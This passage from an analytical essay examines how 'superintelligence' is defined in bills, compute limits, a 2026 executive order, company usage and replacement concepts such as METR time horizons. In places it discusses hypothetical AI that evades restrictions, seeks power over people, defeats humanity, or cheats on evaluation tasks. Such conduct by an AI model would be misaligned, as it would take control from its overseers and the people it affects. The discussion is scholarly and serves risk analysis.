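The bill also lists six "precursor" characteristics, which look more like the companies' thresholds. Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that the bill would prohibit any system with even one of them. They include the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The list is better than the main definition in one respect, because testers can examine each characteristic separately before a system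 is good at everything.

Schlangen objects that they would make today's AI illegal. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is almost exactly what the first characteristic describes. They might answer that they want to pause advanced AI anyway, but the pause would be temporary and the prohibition permanent, so it matters which applies to a given system. The word "greatly" also has no numerical threshold. Anthropic's policy does have one, and Anthropic's staff and METR's still disagreed for months about whether the company had reached it.

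The two American bills clearly improve in one way on the definitions philosophers and AI researchers have proposed, because they also cover a system that someone could easily modify to become superintelligent. Otherwise a company could build a system that was better than people at everything and escape the definition by disabling one or two abilities before an inspection and restoring them afterwards.

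### Computing power as a proxy

Legislators set speed limits because they can't ban journeys that end in a crash. A limit on the computing power used in training works in a similar way. Computing power is only a stand-in for the danger people are worried about, but a developer can calculate it in advance.

Every duty that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would place on companies applies to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. A company that didn't comply would be unable to release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence appears only in the instructions to the department, which would assess whether systems might reach it and propose ways to prevent or manage that, possibly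 including nationalisation. An imprecise definition does little harm there, because nobody could break the law by misunderstanding it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for making officials study superintelligence.

Inspectors could estimate whether a company was able to break such a limit by counting its chips and checking its electricity use. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and manages 40% of that in practice, a developer with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, while one with 10,000 would need more than nine months. MIRI's draft treaty depends on the same kind of inspection. It would track chips and prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the figure in the American bill.

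A fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. A developer could then build the same system without coming near the limit. MIRI's treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research into better methods, but research is much harder to police than a building full of chips. Hawley and Blumenthal would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress passes a resolution approving it. That protects companies from arbitrary changes, but Congress might not approve new definitions as quickly as training methods improve.

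Computing power also matters after training. A developer could train a model below the limit and then give it far more time to reason about each problem, or run a million copies of it. Karnofsky's account of how AI could defeat humanity depends on the number of copies, so a limit on training alone might do little to prevent that outcome. The amount of computing power used in training also doesn't show what a system is good at. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous than a large one trained to generate films, even if only the large one exceeded the limit.

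A crude limit can still be useful. Speed limits don't prevent every crash, and some people could drive safely above them, but they reduce the number of crashes without requiring the police to assess each driver's skill. The comparison works less well for AI because the relationship between computing power and danger changes faster than the relationship between speed and danger. Regulators could therefore use computing power to decide which systems to test, and capability thresholds to decide what to do with them.

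### Starting with a vague limit

Campaigners can ask for a ban without settling any of this first. People often agree on a goal and work out the details later. In 1992, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much warming would be dangerous. If they had insisted on a number, they might never have signed a treaty. The treaty gave them a reason to keep meeting and gave scientists a reason to work out the number.

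That example also supports the critics, since governments took until 2010 to agree on a limit of 2°C, and by then annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by nearly half. Many people who want to ban superintelligence think it could arrive within a few years, which would leave much less time to refine the term. A vague ban might also make people think somebody had dealt with the problem.

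How vague a rule can be depends on the penalty for breaking it. Sanders and Casar's bill would create an agency with expert advisers, which could turn a loose definition into detailed rules. But the bill also provides for prison sentences, and Schlangen points out in Reason that these would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Even if the law survived, prosecutors would have to convince a jury that a system was superintelligent, and the defence could call experts to argue that it wasn't.

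A company would also have reason to exploit the vagueness. Something similar may already have happened with AGI, a term in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a leaked version in which AGI depended on generating $100 billion in profits, and a later one that required independent experts to verify any claim to have built it. The paper argues that such a threshold can give a company reason to postpone the announcement or keep its system's abilities ambiguous. The penalty for reaching AGI under that contract was commercial, and a company whose managers could go to prison for building a superintelligence would have a much stronger incentive not to find out whether they had.

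After the midterm elections, Casar suggested starting with a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill could avoid the word "superintelligence", but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a phrase the existing bill uses once without defining. Casar could borrow Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the rate of progress, but a court might then have to decide whether a 1.97-fold increase was close enough.

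## Companies and governments that change what the word means

The US executive branch has started calling all AI "Super Intelligence", so lawmakers who want to write a law about superintelligence now have to deal with a rival use of the word. Companies have also been giving the word new meanings. Repairing the concept won't do much good if nobody else adopts the better definition.

### The executive order

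President Donald Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new name for AI at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. On 29 September he signed an order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the copy Trump posted also carried the signatures of six technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

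The order justifies the change by claiming, in a passage Giella quotes, that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. This history is doubtful, because the goals were ambitious from the start. John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his co-authors wanted to study how machines might use language, be creative and improve themselves, though they greatly underestimated how long it would take.

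The order also gives a better reason, which is that the most advanced systems do much more than imitate parts of human intelligence. A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis certainly does. But Trump gave the new name to less advanced systems too. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter fits this definition, because its objective is to keep junk out of an inbox, and it predicts which messages are junk and decides where to put them.

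Departments and agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. The same systems will have two names for some time. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects this to be a practical nuisance for people who manage AI in organisations. For example, a company that sells software to a federal agency might find "SI" in the agency's guidance but "AI" in its contract and in state law, and would have to check whether the two terms covered the same products in each case.

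The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence that Congress could enact and to consider whether existing laws should change to match. Kratsios does not seem to have published a proposal by early December, although he may have submitted one privately. On 6 December, Giella was still using the AI statute's definition to explain the term.

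The proposed definition could matter more than the new name. If Kratsios keeps the present definition, Congress would only be changing the name in laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act. If he proposes a narrower one that covers only the most capable systems, it would be closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. But laws that fund AI research in general might then stop covering ordinary machine learning, unless Congress also kept the old term.

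### Resistance and mixed usage

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day with his own order, which has state agencies keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government says. His office's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes this as "declaring the obvious". On the same day, Newsom signed several laws about AI, including one that forbids employers to rely only on AI when they dismiss or discipline someone. Employers in California must therefore follow state rules on AI that a federal official would call rules on Super Intelligence.

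Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to use the word more narrowly. According to Giella, Lieu guaranteed that from next year Congress will not use "SI" for AI in general. He made an exception for leading language models that have reached what he called "the high bar of super intelligence", or come close to it. This is much nearer to Bostrom's concept than to Trump's, but it is vaguer than it looks, because Lieu didn't say where the bar is and included models that only come close to it. His exception also leaves out any superintelligence that isn't a language model.

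The executive branch uses both terms. Giella found a State Department page that calls an international agreement the department's main effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. In October, Trump wrote that anyone who used the old term was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) cites an Axios report that his own White House was still using it. The web page with the order's text has also appeared under a menu that lists "Lead the World in AI" among the administration's priorities.

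Some of the mixed usage is ordinary delay. Scientists had presumably named their projects before the order, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has said it is still updating its communications. Ten weeks of it is therefore weak evidence that the new name will fail. But Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts also consider the name more aspirational than accurate.

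### The new meaning and the five questions

Super Intelligence is defined more precisely than most of its rivals. An official can usually apply the definition without testing the system or comparing it with all humans. Its borderline cases are the same ones that the AI statute already had. A thermostat, for example, has an objective that a person set, and it makes decisions that affect a room. The statute also describes AI systems as building models from what they perceive, which probably excludes an ordinary thermostat, but lawyers could still argue about one that learns when its owner usually gets home.

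The new meaning has very little continuity with the old one. It counts Stockfish as Super Intelligence, although none of the definitions that compare systems with people counts Stockfish as superintelligent. It also includes programs that play chess badly. Strawson worried that philosophers would change the subject by making a vague concept exact. Trump has changed it more thoroughly by giving the name to an existing concept that already had its own name.

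Stanciuc compares the order with Trump's earlier decisions to rename a gulf and a lake. "Gulf of America" annoyed many people, but no other gulf already had that name. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) points out that the new name for AI was already a term of art with a different meaning.

Spelling doesn't reliably keep the two meanings apart, though a defender of the order could argue that it does, since the government's term has a space and capital letters. Giella and Dickey both sometimes spell that term as one word, and Lieu wrote "super intelligence" as two words when he meant the older concept. The two terms also sound the same in a speech or a radio interview.

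The new name is no more fruitful than "artificial intelligence", because both terms cover the same systems and so support the same true generalisations. It is no simpler either, because people who read both federal and state documents have to learn an extra term.

False inferences are a more serious problem, and people could make them in either direction. If a government hospital buys "Super Intelligence" to read X-rays, a doctor might assume that it is better than any radiologist and stop checking its work. A voter who has used Super Intelligence to sort email for years might instead conclude that fears of superintelligence are silly. Trump seems to move between the two meanings. Giella quotes him saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people have to be a little careful with it, a concern that fits superintelligence better than email-sorting software.

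The order also makes "ban superintelligence" ambiguous. A court could still interpret the bills before Congress, because they define the word for their own purposes, but public debate has no agreed definition. Suppose 60% of voters would ban machines far more intelligent than any human, and 10% would ban all AI. If a pollster asks whether they support a ban on super intelligence, and half of them take the question in each sense, about 35% will say yes. That is about 25 percentage points away from the actual support for either ban.

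### Personal, humanist and safe superintelligence

Companies have changed the meaning less drastically, usually by putting an adjective in front of the word. Zuckerberg's letter on "personal superintelligence" describes a system that would help people pursue their goals, create things and become better friends, perhaps through glasses that see what the wearer sees. He doesn't say how to tell when such a system has become superintelligent. He presumably means something more modest than Ngo's definition, which requires a system that could outperform all of humanity working together for a year. Yet Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, uses the same word for systems that he fears people couldn't control.

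In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a plan to build advanced AI that always serves people. He wants these systems to concentrate on particular problems and to have limited autonomy. One of his examples is medical superintelligence, and he cites a Microsoft system that solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors who had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI. Such a system could be enormously valuable, but Morris and colleagues would call it narrow however good it became, because they require a superintelligence to have a wide range of abilities.

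Suleyman also includes service to humanity in his definition of humanist superintelligence. A system that turned against people would no longer fit the definition, so humanist superintelligence is safe by definition. That gives no reason to expect that Microsoft's systems will fit it. As with definitions based on power, this replaces one difficult question with another, which is whether Microsoft can build a humanist superintelligence and how anyone would know that it had succeeded.

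Safe Superintelligence Inc. uses its adjective differently, since calling a superintelligence safe implies that one could be unsafe. But its co-founder Ilya Sutskever has changed what "superintelligence" means. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that he meant a mind that could learn to do every job, rather than one that already knew how. He compared it to a very bright and eager fifteen-year-old. When first built, such a system might do worse than experts at almost everything, and so fail every definition that compares its performance with theirs.

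Because of these differences, an investor who hears that two companies are both close to superintelligence can't infer that they are building similar things. Microsoft could succeed by building a specialist in a single profession, and Sutskever could succeed by building a system that can learn but hasn't yet mastered any profession.

### Whose interests vagueness serves

Some critics think this looseness is useful to the people responsible for it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make this case about AGI in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe several traps for researchers, including an illusion of consensus, in which people appear to share a goal because they use the same word for it. Another is that the goal looks like a neutral engineering matter, although choosing which abilities count as intelligence involves value judgments. They also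 warn that aiming at generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for, and therefore how to test it. They recommend that goals be more specific and more varied, and that more people have a say in choosing them.

Much of this applies to superintelligence at least as well. People arguing about AGI can point to humans as an example of roughly human-level ability, but nobody has an example of superintelligence. The six executives' signatures on Trump's order also clearly show the trap of false consensus. Several of them run companies that describe superintelligence as something they have yet to build, but they signed a document that applies almost the same term to every AI system already in use.

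In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that stories about an inevitable and overwhelming machine give more authority to the people who say they are building it, because they seem to be the only ones qualified to manage it. He says these stories also make the harms AI is already doing, for example through surveillance or unfair automated decisions, look trivial by comparison. In his view, calling superintelligence inevitable makes a political choice about what to build look like a forecast.

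A company can also benefit from a vague definition of superintelligence by setting a low bar when it wants to impress investors and a high one when it faces a ban. An exact public definition would prevent it from using both. The dispute over AGI in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract suggests that companies notice such incentives when money depends on a definition.

It is harder to show that interests explain why people believe in superintelligence in the first place. Good was not selling anything when he wrote about ultraintelligent machines in 1965. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence use the word against the companies, and a company that wanted light regulation would be taking a strange risk by telling the public that its product might end civilisation. O'Sullivan could answer that the warnings make the company seem important whatever the speaker intended, and he may be right. But sunscreen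 manufacturers benefit from the belief that sunlight causes skin cancer, and that belief is true. Judging whether a claim about superintelligence is true requires looking at the evidence for it as well as at who profits.

The same reply applies to the concept of superintelligence. Physicists have kept quantum mechanics even though people sell "quantum" healing. If Meta's marketing and Trump's orders were enough to discredit a concept, anyone could discredit a useful one by misusing its name.

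This is a good defence of the concept but a weaker one of the word. A physicist can dismiss quantum healing by pointing to an exact theory that other physicists accept. Somebody who accuses Zuckerberg of misusing "superintelligence" has to say which definition he has violated, and Zuckerberg could reply that researchers haven't agreed on one. The lack of a settled standard is probably part of why the word is so easy to misuse and the misuse so hard to correct, though misuse doesn't show that the concept is defective.

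### Whether experts can control what a word means

Even if alignment researchers agreed on an excellent definition, they would still have to get other people to use it. Philosophers call this the implementation problem.

Herman Cappelen is pessimistic about deliberate attempts to change a word's meaning. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that what a word means depends largely on things nobody controls, including how people used it in the past and whom they defer to. This draws partly on an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because others in his community could tell the difference. Deciding to mean something else by a word is therefore not enough to change what it means in the community's language.

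Words often change meaning without anyone intending it. According to an example Gareth Evans made famous among philosophers, "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. He helped change what it referred to, even though he was trying to use it correctly.

Steffen Koch, in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering* (2021), replies that people can have some long-term control over meanings even if they lack immediate control. Someone can't lower their blood pressure just by deciding to, but they can lower it over time by running. In the same way, a group that keeps using a word in a new sense, and persuades others to do so, may eventually change its meaning. This seems right, although it doesn't help much if a rival group is promoting a different meaning.

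Max Deutsch (2020) presents conceptual engineers with a dilemma. They can change what they themselves mean by a word with a single sentence, but that is too easy to be interesting. Changing what the word means in the public language would be interesting, but they have no idea how to do it. The easy option may be more useful than Deutsch allows. Two laboratories that write the same definition at the top of their reports can compare their results, even if nobody else knows about the definition. This won't help with a petition, though, because the people who sign it don't read laboratory reports.

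Trump's order is an unusually direct attempt at the difficult option. A president can tell around two million civilian employees what to write, which is far more power over language than any researcher has. So far, the result is a mixture of old and new terms, and a governor has ordered the opposite. But his failure to get quick agreement may be due more to him than to the difficulty of the task. Many Americans will resist a word because Trump chose it, and researchers would not have that handicap.

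Astronomers were more successful at redefining "planet". Only 424 voted on the new definition in 2006, yet textbooks around the world soon stopped calling Pluto a planet. Most people already deferred to astronomers about planets, and hardly anyone's income depended on the result. Even then, the legislature of New Mexico, where Pluto's discoverer had lived, declared that Pluto would be a planet whenever it passed over the state. There is no group that nearly everyone defers to about superintelligence, and a great deal of money and power depends on who counts as having built it.

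Researchers might not need to persuade the public to adopt their technical use of "superintelligence" if it could survive alongside the popular one. Many words have both technical and everyday meanings. Chemists call petrol organic because it consists of carbon compounds, which doesn't confuse shoppers buying organic vegetables. Legal definitions can be even further from ordinary speech. In 2022 a California court ruled that bumblebees could qualify for protection as fish because the relevant law defined "fish" to include invertebrates. Newspapers covered the ruling, but the everyday meaning of "fish" didn't change.

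Other double meanings do cause trouble. Statisticians call a result significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as extreme. In a large enough trial, a drug that shortens a cold by ten minutes can have a statistically significant effect, and a patient who reads "significant" may expect a drug worth buying. Statisticians have complained about this confusion for decades, but it persists.

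A word with two meanings seems to cause confusion when the same people meet both in the same context. This rarely happens with "organic", because few chemists sell vegetables, but it happens with "significant", because doctors and journalists read researchers' statistics. "Superintelligence" is more like "significant", since the people who study it also advise governments, sign petitions and work for the companies that advertise it. A researcher who testifies to Congress about superintelligence next year may first have to explain that her meaning differs from both the Department of Energy's and Microsoft's.

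## Replacements based on specific capabilities

The researcher could avoid having to explain "superintelligence" by describing a specific capability instead, for example by telling Congress that a system can break into a hospital's computers without human help. People have proposed at least eight concepts that could replace the word in some of its uses. They designed these concepts for different purposes, such as forecasting economic growth or predicting when AI research will be automated, so a concept that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

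### Abilities that bring power

Bostrom himself supplied one of the earliest replacements in his 2014 book, where he listed six "cognitive superpowers" that a system might have: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. He wanted to explain how software in a laboratory could end up controlling the world, so he chose the six for their strategic value. The list omits other abilities, such as writing poetry, that a superintelligence would presumably also have.

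This list is easier to test than "virtually all domains of interest", though Bostrom set no measurable level for any of the six superpowers. He also didn't mean it to replace the general concept. He thought that building a machine with even one superpower would probably require solving AI in general, and that a system able to improve its own intelligence could then acquire the other five. If he was right, laboratories would rarely see one superpower without the rest. Hacking now looks like an exception, since AI is already very good at finding security flaws and nobody has shown that it can plan better than a government.

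*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, proposes a more careful concept with three conditions. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents with reasonable accuracy what would happen if the system gained power over people and its surroundings. A program that designs viruses better than any biologist might meet the first condition but neither of the others.

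Carlsmith wanted an argument whose steps could each have a probability. He gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build such systems by 2070, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to. He thought it 40% likely that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, and 65% likely that some systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. He gave a 40% chance that this would grow until nearly everyone had lost power, and a 95% chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the overall risk, about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. A reader who would change only the first 40%, to 80%, can work out that their own estimate is about 10%. People who argue about whether superintelligence would be dangerous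 can't easily do this, because many of them use the word to mean the ability, the motive and the success together.

The three conditions also help show what researchers should investigate next. Current models may already have advanced capability, since AI has beaten debate champions at persuasion. Testers can learn something about planning by giving agents long tasks. Strategic awareness is harder to test, because a model can write a good essay on the uses of power without applying that knowledge when it plans. Carlsmith's concept leaves out threats that don't require an AI system to plan, such as terrorists using one as a tool or institutions slowly ceasing to need people.

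### Effects on the world

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who was then directing grants at Open Philanthropy, instead defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted to know how soon to expect such a change and how to spend money before it came, so it hardly mattered which abilities caused it. In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra suggested a more precise threshold of economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. If growth rose from 3% to 30% a year, the world economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23.

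This definition covers possibilities that most definitions of superintelligence miss. A few hundred million cheap, competent AI workers could transform the economy without any of them being better than the best human at anything. The definition also allows for AI that is weak at visual perception, as long as people can find it enough work that doesn't involve looking at things.

But laboratory tests cannot show whether a model is transformative, because that depends partly on whether governments allow people to use it and how quickly companies reorganise. A system that could defeat humanity but was still waiting for an opportunity would have had no effect yet, so growth figures would not show the danger. "Transformative AI" is therefore much more useful for long-range planning than for deciding whether to release a model.

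### Services in place of a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that very capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that could together do any task, including developing new services. Someone who wanted a bridge might use one service to survey the river, another to draw up designs and a third to check them for faults, and none of these services would need long-term goals for the bridge.

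Drexler wanted to block the false inference from "AI can do everything" to "there is an AI that wants something". His concept of "comprehensive AI services" does this well, because a reader can picture the services without picturing a mind behind them. It does less well on precision, because "comprehensive" raises the same difficulty as "virtually all domains". Two people could agree on what every service can do but disagree about how many tasks are still missing.

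Gwern Branwen had already argued, in a 2016 essay, that people would have strong economic reasons to build agents anyway, because an agent that can run searches and try out its own ideas will usually be more useful than a tool that waits for instructions. Branwen has been largely right so far, since the leading companies now sell agents and testers design tasks for them. Some of those agents work in teams with a separate job for each, which is closer to what Drexler described. The difference between a team and a single agent matters less if one agent directs all the others, because its goals could then shape what they all do.

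### Milestones in AI research

Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion often watch for the abilities that would start one. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, uses a series of such milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In numerical terms, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 such agents, which together could do as much coding as 180,000 engineers as good as its best one.

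The next milestones are a system that can do everything the best AI researcher does, including choosing experiments, and a system that is vastly better at AI research. The last is superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *AI 2027* therefore keeps the concept of superintelligence and adds more precise ones.

A company could observe most of what the numerical definition requires, and the milestone clearly connects to Good's prediction, which depends only on machines being good at designing machines. But the milestone doesn't measure other dangers. A system might help someone make a biological weapon long before it could replace an engineer. Forecasters also have to estimate how much faster research would go once coding was nearly free.

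Cotra starts from a doubling in Anthropic's overall rate of progress and works backwards to estimate how much AI has multiplied the value of its researchers' labour. Computing power accounts for part of that progress and isn't growing any faster, so she estimates that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments contribute equally to better methods, a simple economic model implies that the multiple for labour is the square of that figure, or four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which leads Cotra to guess that the true multiple is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. These figures depend heavily on the model. An outsider who knew only that progress had doubled couldn't tell whether AI had made each researcher four or 12 times as productive, so a milestone defined by effects can't replace one defined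 by abilities.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used replacement. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed a given proportion of the time, usually half.

METR starts by paying skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs each AI agent on each task six times, and people check suspicious successes for cheating. Agents usually do worse as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

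P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply P falls as t increases. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

Measuring longer time horizons requires longer tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. By May it was warning that even this collection couldn't give reliable results above 16 hours, so it added much longer tasks for its November update. Kinniment and colleagues reported in that update that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. They also reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on the newer tasks with checkable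 answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

This measure is very useful for forecasting AI progress, though people can easily misread it. Its unit is easy to understand, and its trend has been regular enough to support predictions, which the concept of superintelligence has never offered.

### What a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean

A 27-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent could replace an employee for three or four days. The people METR times have little or no background in the project, like a new freelancer, and an employee who knows the code might need far less time. METR also chooses tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer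 can check.

A 50% success rate can also combine very different results on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. A manager would want to know which of these groups a new job belonged to, but couldn't tell from the time horizon.

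Time horizons can be very different in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in those areas had also grown exponentially, but from different starting points, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon is 27 hours in one field, a horizon two orders of magnitude shorter would be about 16 minutes.

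Judgment seems to be a particular weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, and METR rates recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year ago models were clearly below it. But companies can train a model on a million programming problems and have a computer mark every answer, while nobody can do the same for deciding which research project is worth a year's work.

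Results from real jobs suggest the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, he finds that the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. It is doubtful that the gap will close that soon, because Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

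*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured 27 hours, as in the newest results, could really be about 12 or about 62. At the present rate, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, although ErnestScribbler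 warns that METR could also have distorted the trend if it gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

Time horizons also depend on people being able to do the tasks. No one has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so we don't know how many hours a proof would take an unaided expert. A time horizon can measure AI's abilities up to the limits of what people can do, but it can't measure the abilities beyond those limits that most writers on superintelligence have in mind.

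### Super-equipped and superhumanly adaptable

Some critics would replace "superintelligence" with another general term rather than a list of abilities. One proposal is "super-equipped intelligence". Its proponent argues that the advances cited by people who predict superintelligence, such as faster processing, larger memories and instant copying, are only better equipment for the kind of thinking that already exists. A dragster is likewise much faster than a bicycle but is still just a wheeled vehicle. On this view, the danger comes from familiar faults operating at great speed and scale. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL needs no superhuman insight to kill its crew. It does so because people have told it both to complete the mission and to hide the mission's purpose.

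The new term would direct attention to things engineers can control, such as how many copies of a system are running and what each has access to. The argument for it is weaker, because it relies on a theory that there are exactly eight ways to resolve conflicting information and demands, so that a system can get better at the eight but never find a ninth. Even if that were true, a system far better than people at all eight might still be beyond their control. Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence already consist of better-equipped minds, so the criticism applies mainly to his quality form.

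The same proponent suggests that an answer nobody could ever explain to a human, even with enough time and background, wouldn't be intelligent. But people may be unable to supervise a system even if they could, in principle, understand everything it does. A person could check any of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but reading them all at ten seconds each would take more than five years without sleep.

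*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, proposes replacing the term AGI, but its replacement is closer to superintelligence. A superhuman adaptable intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. The paper proposes measuring it by how quickly it learns.

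They object to "general" because they think humans are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because people are bad at it, and programmers can easily write a chess program that beats him. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method works best on every possible problem. Because energy is limited, they expect a system that concentrates on folding proteins to beat one that must also fold laundry.

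The theorem gives Goldfeder and colleagues less support than they suggest. It covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. Someone who learns algebra gets better at physics and economics too. Claude, a general-purpose model, helped to prove a theorem that no specialised program had proved. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to examples like this that successful general models specialise internally, by sending different tasks to different parts. That may be true, but a single system with many specialised parts can still do many things, and people who fear superintelligence aren't worried about how it is organised inside.

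Measuring how fast a system learns avoids an endless checklist of skills, but someone still has to choose the tasks. If one system learns law in a day and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, ranking them requires deciding which subject matters more. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open what makes a task useful. Their best point is that current skill can be a poor guide to danger. A test of hacking skill would rate a system safe if it knew nothing about hacking on Monday, but that rating would mean very little if the system could learn the subject by Tuesday.

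### The proposals compared

This table judges each proposal by the five questions for a definition. "High" for fruitfulness means high for the purpose given.

| Proposal | Precision | Continuity | Fruitfulness | Simplicity | Likely false inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
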